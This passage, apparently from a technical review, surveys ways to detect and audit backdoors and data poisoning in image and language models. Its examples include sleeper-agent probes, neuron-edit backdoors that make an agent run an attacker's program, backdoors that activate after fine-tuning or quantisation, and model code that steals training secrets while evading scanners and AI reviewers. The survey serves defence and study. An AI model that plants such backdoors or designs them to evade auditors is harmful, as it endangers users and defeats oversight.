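Poison adds variance along the line that joins the two groups' centres. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with the target label is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the centres, the covariance of the whole class is

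$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

Suppose a layer has just two activations, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1 among clean examples. The poisoned examples have the same spread, but their mean is 10 units away along the second activation.

| Poisoned share | Variance of first activation | Variance of second activation | Direction the method picks |
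|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 10 | second |
| 5% | 9 | 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75 | first |

When 10% of the examples are poisoned, the poisoned ones score 82 on average and the clean ones 2. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned, so they would delete 150 out of 1,000, including nearly all 100 poisoned ones. When 5% are poisoned, the method scores examples along the first activation, where the two groups are identical. It would delete 75 examples and catch about four of the 50 poisoned ones, even though the groups are ten standard deviations apart along the second activation.

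Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This condition is conservative, requiring a gap of 23 units in the 10% example, where 10 was enough. The required gap is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, so a group one hundredth the size must be ten times further away to stand out equally.

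Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. With 500, one round of deletion left at most seven poisoned images in each of the eight attacks they highlight, and the retrained networks responded to the trigger about as rarely as networks trained without poisoned images. With 250, up to 57 remained. The backdoor had worked least well in the two attacks that left the most poisoned images, which suggests that a network must learn a trigger thoroughly before the trigger can be detected in its activations. The method found nothing useful when applied to raw pixels.

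### Correcting for the spread of clean data

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the 5% case in the example is common in practice. A single-pixel backdoor began to work at around 64 poisoned images, but the spectral signatures method detected them only when there were more than 256. Between those counts, the method removed so many clean images and so few poisoned ones that retraining made the backdoor stronger.

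To fix this, they whiten the activations so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example, dividing the first activation by 3 gives it a variance of 1, and the second activation's variance of 5.75 then stands out. The whitening has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone, because using all the examples would give both activations a variance of exactly 1 and erase the signal.

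The auditor doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a small corrupted group can distort the estimated mean and covariance. The estimator's guarantee assumes that the clean data is Gaussian and requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of activations and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction. With 4,096 activations and 5% poison, that is about seven billion examples, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the activations to a small number of high-variance directions, which may discard the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

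It also avoids relying on a single direction. With $\tilde h_i$ for the whitened activations and $\tilde\Sigma$ for their covariance, the score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{q\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right).$$

Setting $q=0$ weights all directions equally, and a very large $q$ counts only the top one. Hayase and colleagues use $q=4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with ordinary variance. The choice of $q$ matters when an attacker divides the poison among several triggers, because no single direction then captures all of it. With 250 poisoned images and two triggers, using the top direction alone left 97 of them in the data, equal weights left 69, and $q=4$ left 30.

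Whitening can't help when poisoned and clean examples overlap. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had no visible trigger, and the experimenters ran the spectral method on the target class alone. It flagged 135 images and, for most pairs of classes, caught none of the 100 poisoned ones. Flagging the same number at random, 15% of the images, would have caught about 15, so the poisoned images must have lain unusually close to the centre along the direction searched. SPECTRE had a similar problem in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. Again with the target class known, it separated poisoned images from clean ones on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

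Both methods require an estimate of the fraction of training data that is poisoned, which determines how much to delete, but they are still used. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the 2018 method to models of program code.

### Which training examples support each other?

Spectral methods assume that poisoned examples produce unusual activations in the network. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every method needs some assumption of this kind. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in a photograph collection without changing any labels. A classifier trained on these photographs was more likely to predict "cat" for other pictures that contained a hat. Someone could have collected much the same dataset without altering any photographs. A test that examines only the data must give the same result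 in both cases, so it either flags the unaltered dataset or misses the attack.

The argument seems right for triggers that could occur naturally. It is weaker in practice for a pattern that no camera would produce, although calling a pattern unnatural already assumes something about photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on images with some feature when $k$ training examples have that feature. The output here is how strongly the model prefers an image's given label to the alternatives. The feature's strength is then the gain from one more example,

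$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

A successful backdoor must be strong at some number $k$ of poisoned examples, since the trigger has no effect without poison and controls the model's output with enough of it. If another feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the planted one instead. That reasoning doesn't help a client who wants to know whether there was tampering.

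To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear surrogate for each image $z$:

$$\text{output at }z\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i},$$

where $S'$ is the half used for training. The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much example $i$ raises the output at $z$. If networks trained with example $i$ average 2.3 at $z$ and those without it average 2.1, the weight is about 0.2. Linearity here means that the effects of training examples add up. The networks themselves can be as nonlinear as they like.

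For a feature shared by a group $P$ of $p$ examples, the strength is approximately

$$s\approx\frac1p\sum_{z\in P}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in P}w_{z,i}-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\notin P}w_{z,i}\Big).$$

Poisoned examples therefore form a group whose members strongly support one another's labels. Finding the best group would take too long, so the algorithm starts from random groups, swaps members as long as that improves the group, and scores each example by how often it appears in the final groups.

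When the researchers checked their assumption using the true poisoned group, the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven of eight attacks. In the eighth it was 0.61. Poison made up 5% of that training set, so a random half held about 1,250 poisoned images, and the backdoor worked equally well with a few more or fewer. The curve $g(k)$ was therefore nearly flat there, and a linear fit around that subset size could not capture the steep part of the curve elsewhere. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. An auditor might have to try several subset sizes and train a new collection of networks for each.

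After the algorithm deleted its top-scoring examples, the retrained networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks. Spectral signatures did far worse on mislabelled poison. In one attack with 1.5% poison, they raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% with no defence to 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 results. One possible reason for the difference is that Tran and colleagues took each attack's poison from a single class, so their poisoned images shared other features besides the trigger.

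The surrogates' practical advantage is also narrower than their theory suggests. In six of the eight attacks, a rival method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, gave better accuracy on both clean and triggered images. The algorithm would also delete images from an unpoisoned dataset, because every dataset has a strongest feature.

### Linear probes on language models

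Many auditors of language models can't see the training data, but they may still be able to record activations. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could detect when a prompt would set off one of the sleeper-agent backdoors. They used two texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text, and the difference between the two vectors gave a direction $u$. The probe's score for a new prompt is $h(x)\cdot u$, where $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token.

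For the backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, this probe separated triggered prompts from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. It did not separate the two groups on the same base model without the backdoor, so it wasn't simply detecting the year in the prompt.

The question about helpfulness mattered less than one might expect. Pairs built on questions with an obvious factual answer reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though the researchers could pick that direction only because they knew which prompts were triggered. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance among coding questions showed whether the model was about to write insecure code, a signal so large that many directions overlap with it. The researchers caution that their method of planting the backdoor may have created this signal, and that a model that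 became deceptive on its own might lack it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still uses the experiment as its example of detecting a sleeper agent with a probe.

Later tests cover more backdoors, but many train the probe on labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor would have only if they already knew about the backdoor. Reese and colleagues trained such probes after every transformer block of TrojAI's language models, partly to locate the trojan in the network. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports perfect separation in models that reason in activation vectors instead of words, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

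That paper also gives a reason to expect a backdoor to leave some linear trace. A model with a linear last layer scores each answer $y$ by multiplying its final state $h$ by a row of weights $W_y$. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer and $\hat y$ the attacker's. The quantity $(W_{y^*}-W_{\hat y})\cdot h$ is positive when the correct answer scores higher and negative when the attacker's does. But this guarantees only that one triggered state can be separated from one clean state, and computing the quantity requires knowing the attacker's answer.

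*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on fine-tuned language models backdoored with a simple trigger. Once the models had learned the backdoor well, all the activation-based detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.94, counting only triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked. However, attackers can train a model so that such detectors fail.

A linear probe can fail to detect triggered prompts even without such an attacker. Suppose clean prompts score near 0, one trigger moves the score to +3 and another moves it to −3. If both triggers are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5, even though the triggered prompts are easy to tell apart by their distance from zero.

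*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an input's whitened activations lie from the average of a clean sample, and adds a spectral score for how the activations change from layer to layer. The spectral score is high when most of the change is along a single direction. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the detector's average AUROC was 0.98 across three text datasets, four models and four attacks.

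*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares detectors on password-locked behaviour, refusals and planted bias using AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. A running service has to set a threshold, though. DUP sets one that should flag 5% of clean inputs. On film reviews, it missed 44% of triggered inputs to BERT, an older language model, when the trigger was a grammatical pattern, and 32% of triggered inputs to a small Llama model when the trigger was a rare word.

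### Checking labels with an encoder that never saw them

Activations from a poisoned model can also obscure signs of poisoning. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that changes training labels but not images, so an auditor has to find the false labels. Changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels gave the attack a 99.7% success rate.

One simple check counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours in feature space carry a different label. Dey and Islam ran it in several feature spaces. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, the AUROC was 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, hardly better than guessing, because the network had learned to fit the false labels. The AUROC was 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, and 0.995 on features from the same kind of network as the poisoned one, trained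 on correct labels.

Their most effective check against an attacker unaware of it is linear. It compares an image's features $f_i$ with the average $\mu_c$ of each class:

$$p_i=\max_c f_i\cdot\mu_c-f_i\cdot\mu_{\tilde y_i},$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the label under audit. A high score means that another class fits the image better. To limit contamination by false labels, the check drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculates the average. Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the classifier:

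| Attack | Success, no defence | Success after SPECTRE (10,000 images deleted) | Success after class-average check (images deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% (2,981) |
| dog to cat | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% (2,728) |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, since a real defender doesn't know the poison fraction or the target class. If the auditor could supply the target class, SPECTRE would be roughly competitive on dogs and cats.

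The DINOv2 encoder doesn't improve every method. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups without using labels to compare individual images, scored 0.903 inside the cat class on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. Methods that search for an unusual group need a network that has learned the backdoor, but such a network makes label-checking methods less effective.

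An attacker who knows about the class-average check can choose label flips that evade it. When the dog-to-cat attack did this, the class-average check caught 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same ones. Part of the weakness comes from linearity, because using one average per class creates a smooth boundary that the attacker can avoid crossing. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the class-average check but only five that passed the neighbour check.

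Dey and Islam also try to predict where an audit will work before any attack takes place. For each ordered pair of classes, they count the images that could be relabelled from the first class to the second and still have at least half their neighbours agree with the new label. The count is zero for 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 pairs, so an attacker has no label flips for those pairs that would pass the neighbour check. For one of them, truck to deer, the class-average check removed the backdoor. In the three attacks they tested on pairs with non-zero counts (72 to 265), about a quarter of triggered images were still classified as the attacker's class.

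This is weak evidence for a general rule. Dey and Islam trained classifiers for only four pairs, one of the 29 with a count of zero and three of the four with the highest counts. The 57 pairs with counts from 1 to 43 are untested. The counts also come from the neighbour check, while the retraining results come from the class-average check, and a flip that one check catches can pass the other.

The encoder also can't make the prediction alone, because the count uses correct labels, which someone auditing labels doesn't have. A trusted dataset with the same classes might substitute for them. The encoder must also represent the classes well. DINOv2 does this on CIFAR-10, where its nearest-neighbour accuracy is 96.3%, but Dey and Islam didn't test the method on less familiar images such as medical scans.

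## What do scans miss, and what do original weights and training records add?

A scan's result applies to one file at one moment. A backdoor may not work yet at the time of the scan, or it may be in a file the auditor didn't scan, such as the model's code. Auditors can catch some of these cases if they have more than the finished model, such as the weights it started from or a record of how the developer trained it.

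### Backdoors that start working after the scan

Many companies download a backbone, a large pretrained network, and adapt it to their own task. BadBone, an attack from 2026, plants a backdoor that works only after one kind of adaptation, prompt learning. In prompt learning, the user typically leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains an extra input, such as a pattern of pixels added to every picture. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time in one test before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterward.

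The researchers ran six published defences on the poisoned models. Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches, and ABS, which stimulates single neurons, flagged none of the six models, as expected, because there is no working trigger to find before adaptation. MNTD, a meta-classifier that classifies a model by its outputs on chosen queries, flagged the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. This suggests that the planted behaviour leaves some trace before it becomes active, but the result means little without MNTD's false-alarm rate on clean models of the same type. CLP, a repair method, suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use.

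The obvious response is to scan the adapted model together with its prompt. Help Net Security reports no test of this, though the researchers suggest checking how a model responds to the prompt alone and to the trigger alone. The attack depends on the attacker anticipating the user's task and on the user adopting the supplier's recommended mapping from the model's original classes to the new ones. In one case where the attacker's guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its intended task, so the user would have noticed a problem.

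In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues use the victim's fine-tuning as part of the attack. This is a problem for defenders, who have often fine-tuned models on clean data to weaken backdoors. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* also found in 2024 that the original backdoors were still present in models from which standard defences appeared to have removed them, and that an attacker could reactivate them while the model was in use.

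Quantisation can also activate a backdoor, as in the models that Neural Cleanse passed before compression and flagged afterwards. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that usually have the same value, with weights 0.24 and −0.26. Together they contribute −0.02 times that value. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5 gives 0 and −0.5, which makes the contribution 25 times as large. In a clean network such rounding errors mostly cancel, but an attacker who knows how users will round the weights can make the errors add up on triggered inputs.

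A popular model may circulate in many quantised versions, and scanning them all raises the chance of a false alarm. If its errors were independent, a scanner that wrongly flags 2% of clean files would have an 18% chance of flagging at least one of ten clean versions.

Adapters create a similar problem. A supplier can publish a small adapter for a trusted base model, and a scan of the base will miss a backdoor in the adapter. The auditor has to scan the two together. Merging them first can dilute the adapter's traces among the much larger weights of the base, so it also makes sense to examine the adapter separately.

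### Backdoors in the model's code

Suppliers often publish code along with the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half require users to run such code. The researchers built an attack in which only the code is malicious. When a company fine-tunes the model on private data, the code picks out secrets such as card numbers and access keys and makes the model memorise them. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker can retrieve the secrets with specially formatted queries.

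In the main experiments, the researchers recovered over 98% of the artificial secrets exactly. The model's score on its ordinary task fell by at most 2.9% compared with clean fine-tuning. A scan of the downloaded weights would miss this attack because the backdoor enters the weights only when the victim trains the model.

The automated checking tools Bandit, Semgrep, ModelScan and YARA raised no alerts, so an auditor who combined them with a scan of the weights could still miss the attack.

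Li and colleagues also had AI models review the code, 20 times with Gemini 3 Pro and ten times with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the reviews identified a backdoor or the theft of training data. The instructions asked for a general safety review and didn't mention backdoors, because an unsuspecting user wouldn't. The review that the researchers print rated the unusual handling of gradients a high risk to data integrity, but treated it as poor engineering. It recommended isolating that component, which might have led a careful engineer to the attack. A reviewer told to look for backdoors might do better, but the researchers didn't test this.

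A 500-step gradient-based search for the trigger in the fine-tuned model also recovered nothing, even though the researchers gave it a fixed fragment of the planted output. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, reduced the attack's success to zero. But it also removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning, and malicious code could switch the protection off.

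Comparing the code with a trusted version seems more promising. The attack's files imitated components of Hugging Face's official library, so a line-by-line comparison would show the additions. A user can also load the weights with the official version, if one exists, instead of the supplier's code. For a new architecture, someone has to trace what the code does with the training data.

The attack also left signs in the training run, which took 13.8% longer and used 134 MB more memory. An engineer would recognise the extra time as suspicious only with a record of how long the same job takes with trusted code. The reported loss looked normal because the code left out the attack's own loss. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how much each layer changes at every step.

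### A backdoor in seven neurons

In November 2026, researchers at Microsoft described Lazarus, a backdoor that consists of a few edited neurons in a finished language model (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). In their example, an AI agent works normally until the date 2027-01-01 appears in its terminal, then downloads and runs an attacker's program. The program runs with the agent's permissions, which limit the damage it can do.

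The edit is in the last feed-forward layer, where neuron $n$ contributes

$$a_n(h)\,w_n^d,\qquad a_n(h)=\operatorname{silu}(w_n^g\cdot h)\,(w_n^u\cdot h).$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input. The gate weights $w_n^g$ and the "up" weights $w_n^u$ determine how strongly the neuron responds, and the "down" weights $w_n^d$ determine what it adds to the output. The function silu is close to zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

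Some neurons barely affect the model's ordinary predictions. In two of the three models in the study, the researchers could switch off 128 of them with very little effect. Lazarus changes a few of these dormant neurons so that each responds to the trigger by promoting one token of the attacker's command.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for terminal agents, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer. If each weight vector has about 4,000 entries, which is typical for a model of this size, the edit changes about 84,000 of eight billion weights, or one in 95,000. The edit needs no poisoned training data, so a budget curve based on the poison fraction does not measure how hard this attack is.

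The attack succeeded in 98.8% of triggered test sessions, using only 23 example sessions to fit the edit. The edited model never produced the command in 2,169 sessions without the trigger, so the true rate on similar sessions is probably below 0.14%. The attack did worse on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with 51% success from 23 examples and 83.7% from about 2,400. These figures come from the model's predictions in recorded sessions, so they don't directly measure how often a freely acting agent would carry out the command.

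Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the edit. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and each of two edited versions solved 37. With one attempt per task, that gap could easily be chance. On the two mathematics competitions, the edited versions scored 0 to 4.2 percentage points lower than the original. A buyer with only the edited model would have no original score to compare.

Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. But developing such an attack may not take much expertise, since an AI coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, produced the central idea in February 2026.

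*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five language models could plant backdoors by editing weights directly, without seeing examples of the task or running the target model. All five succeeded on a small digit classifier, where one edit changed just six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on an image network and a small language model.

### How well can auditors find the edit without the original?

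Microsoft's announcement recommended using AI agents to audit weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected that the announcement gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs (ITPro, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

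Zeng and colleagues had two AI models audit 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time, with up to two hours for each. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

| AI auditor | Models under audit | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
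| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits but never judged a model clean, so a buyer can't use it to identify safe models. Opus gave a clear answer almost every time, but a third of the models it called clean had a backdoor. At these rates, if 1 in 1,000 models had such an edit, about 7% of Astra's alarms and 3% of Opus's would be correct. Both percentages are rough because they are based on one and two false alarms, respectively.

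The researchers also built an automatic detector that needs less compute and uses five measurements. Two are based on how the AI auditors had recognised edited neurons, and measure whether the lengths of a neuron's three weight vectors are unusually large or small for the layer. The other three are based on the design of the attack. For the neuron with the largest down vector, they measure the length of that vector, how closely it points towards a single output token, and how closely the neuron's gate and up vectors align.

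Using all five measurements, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The two measurements from the AI auditors alone also caught 32 edited models but wrongly flagged 10 clean ones. If 1 model in 1,000 were edited, only about 1% of the combined detector's alarms would be correct.

The 91.4% figure is probably too optimistic for a new model. All 114 edited models came from three base models and two types of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination. The researchers divided the individual models between training and testing, so the training set would usually contain very similar models to the ones being tested. A fairer test would exclude one base model and all its variants from training.

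Kirkwood's point about an attacker who designs around the scanner is also still valid. The paper's mathematical guarantee of detection applies, under certain conditions, to edits that use one neuron per token of the command. An edit with a different structure may not be covered, and the researchers call for tests on other kinds of edits.

### Comparing a model with its original

Microsoft's stronger recommendation is to compare every model with its declared base, the model that the supplier claims to have started from. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, the auditor only needs to check that each file has the same cryptographic hash as the matching file in the base model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

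A fine-tuned model differs from its base for legitimate reasons, so the auditor has to look at how the changes are distributed. Training changes weights "broadly and diffusely", in the words of Microsoft's announcement. The reason is that an example's gradient for the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the input's value and $\delta_i$ is how much the loss $L$ would change with the neuron's total input. Few of these products are exactly zero for every example, so thousands of examples together change almost every weight a little. An attacker who edits particular neurons leaves the others alone.

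A simple way to compare two versions is to compute the relative change of each neuron's weight vector,

$$r_n=\frac{\lVert w'_n-w_n\rVert}{\lVert w_n\rVert}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning changes the vectors in a layer by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If an attacker replaces one vector with an unrelated one of the same length, the old and new vectors will be nearly at right angles, so $r_n$ will be about $\sqrt2$, or 141%. That is about 700 standard deviations above the average.

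Dormant neurons should stand out even more. When a neuron is almost inactive on ordinary inputs, its down weights get almost no gradient, so ordinary fine-tuning should change them little. The contrast may be weaker with optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients.

Wang, Lu and Li counted how many weights changed in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The model sorted news articles into four categories, and the backdoor made it label any article that ended with a certain word "Sports". Each row compares a model with the version it started from.

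| Change to the model | Weights changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning, all weights | over 99.99% | 0.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning, adapter | 69% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, all weights | 99.8% | 100% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning, adapter | 97% | 100% |
| Direct edits by GPT-6 Astra (three models) | 0.02% to 0.11% | 100% |

The count easily distinguishes direct edits from training, but it doesn't distinguish poisoned training from clean training. An auditor who finds only diffuse changes therefore can't rule out a backdoor from poisoned data. An adapter supplied as a separate file already contains the difference from the base model, but that difference is just as diffuse whether or not the training data were poisoned.

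What a comparison reveals also depends on which original the auditor uses. One of the direct edits changed 119,300 weights in a model that the researchers had already fine-tuned. An auditor who compares the edited model with the fine-tuned version sees only those changes, but one who compares it with the original Qwen model sees 494 million changed weights and has to find the edit among them by size or pattern. Developers should therefore keep every intermediate version, and Microsoft recommends repeating the comparison after each update.

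Quantised copies need another method because rounding changes nearly every weight. If the supplier states the exact quantisation procedure, the auditor can apply it to the original weights and compare the result with the supplied copy. If not, the auditor can check for weights that changed by more than half the distance between neighbouring levels. Simple rounding can't cause a change that large, so it needs an explanation. This limit doesn't apply to quantisation methods that adjust weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

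Even a small, concentrated change doesn't prove tampering. Developers edit weights directly to correct factual errors, and Wang, Lu and Li cite recent work in which language models repaired faults in other networks by changing very few weights. The auditor should ask why the change was made and test what it does.

Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights. This is plausible, but the paper's detection experiments withheld those weights, so the results don't show how often comparing a model with its original weights would catch an edit or falsely flag an ordinary fine-tuned model.

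The comparison also depends on a trustworthy original. If the attacker supplied the base model, as in BadBone, the two files can match and both contain the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests, which record a model's origin and modifications. A signature shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since, but the model may have had a backdoor when it was signed. Microsoft is working on signatures and automatic weight analysis for Foundry, its AI platform, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

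### Checking how the developer trained the model

Training records can help where a weight comparison can't. For example, Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning log records weights and data during training, and a verifier checks it by re-running some steps. If someone edits the model after training, a hash comparison will show that the released file doesn't match the log's last entry. An edit in the middle of training produces a jump in the weights that training on the logged data wouldn't reproduce, but the verifier has to re-run that part of the training to find it.

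Keeping and checking training records can take a lot of storage and computation. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 saved versions take up 16 TB, not counting the optimiser's data. Suppose the log divides training into 1,000 equal segments and one is false. Re-running ten random segments takes 1% of the original computation and has a 1% chance of including the false one. Raising that chance to 95% requires re-running 950 segments.

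If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents and logs them correctly, every step in the log passes verification. Proof-of-learning shows that the weights result from training on the logged data, but not whether those data are poisoned.

A proof of training data is meant to establish exactly which data produced a model. The developer can publish a hash of the dataset and the order of the examples, so that swapping the data later would be detected. A verifier then checks parts of the training against this commitment. This could expose a developer who declares a clean dataset but secretly adds poisoned examples.

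Suppose the developer scatters 250 undeclared poisoned documents at random over 1,000 segments. About 221 segments contain at least one, so re-running just 12 random segments gives a 95% chance of including an affected one. A single false segment would be far harder to find, but the verifier must also be able to measure the difference the documents make. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. At that scale, one poisoned document makes up about 0.0006% of a segment. Its effect could be smaller than the tolerance the verifier allows for hardware noise, unless the hardware can reproduce the calculation exactly.

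The proof is valid even if the declared dataset contains poisoned documents, so someone still has to recognise them, which may be very hard. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, even a filter given the poisoning method and the subject flagged few of the poisoned examples.

In proof-of-training-steps, a 2025 proposal, an independent auditor checks during training that the developer is following the declared data batches, architecture and settings. The developer can then stop a corrupted run early instead of paying to finish it, but the auditor needs access throughout. As with a proof of training data, a developer can pass the check while training on poisoned data, as long as the declared batches include it.

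These methods all need the developer's cooperation, and the developer may consider the data and intermediate weights trade secrets. The methods suit a company that pays a contractor to train a model and can demand records in the contract. Someone who downloads a model without any records can't reconstruct them.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

Training data remain useful after a backdoor has caused harm. CodeTracer, from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, starts from insecure code written by an AI coding assistant and looks for the training examples that taught the assistant to write it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* explains that the investigator needs the fine-tuning data and an incident report that includes the prompt and the resulting code, but does not need gradients or logs from training.

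The tool first uses GPT-4.1 to summarise the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names. It then searches the training data for code with similar logic and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, it uses GPT-4.1 to check whether each of those files contains the same unsafe pattern.

The researchers hid a small number of poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. They tested three kinds of insecure code, including web requests with certificate checks turned off. CodeTracer missed less than 3% of the poisoned examples, and removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar, not counting the cost of retraining. The miss rate stayed at a few percent when attackers padded the malicious functions with filler code or added comments to mislead GPT-4.1.

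A low miss rate matters because backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples. If the tool misses 3% of 250 poisoned examples, seven or eight remain, fewer than any of the thresholds in the earlier comparison of attacks. The limit of 500 files could be a problem for attacks that need more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 for their hidden tool call, so a single search would leave at least 250 in the data. The investigator would then have to remove the files it found and search again.

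It is harder to know how many clean files CodeTracer would wrongly flag. Help Net Security points out that all three insecure patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean test files include similar examples. Finding a file with disabled certificate checks doesn't show that an attacker put it there, because programmers make that mistake themselves. CodeTracer also can't replace a scan before deployment, because its search can begin only after someone has noticed a bad output.

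The checks and the records they need depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor:

| Planting route | Check that can reveal it | Records or files needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poison in the declared training data | data screening; tracing after a bad output | training data; for tracing, the prompt and output too |
| Poison that the developer kept out of the declared data | re-running parts of the training | declared data, intermediate weights and training settings |
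| Poisoned adapter | trigger search or behavioural audit of the adapter and base together | adapter and base model |
| Direct edit of a finished model | comparison with the version before the edit; search for unusual neurons | trusted earlier weights for the comparison, none for the search |
| Backdoor that adaptation activates | scan after adaptation | adapted model, including any trained prompt |
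| Backdoor that quantisation activates | scan after quantisation | the exact file in use |
| Malicious model code | comparison with official code; tracing what the code does with training data | source code and, for the comparison, a trusted version |

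## Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

All the detectors described so far miss some backdoors that a better detector might catch, but no practical detector can find certain others if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a client who pays an outside company to train a model. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and sells applicants small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that get any application approved.

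### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares the honest training procedure with the attacker's version of it. A test $A$ examines one model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

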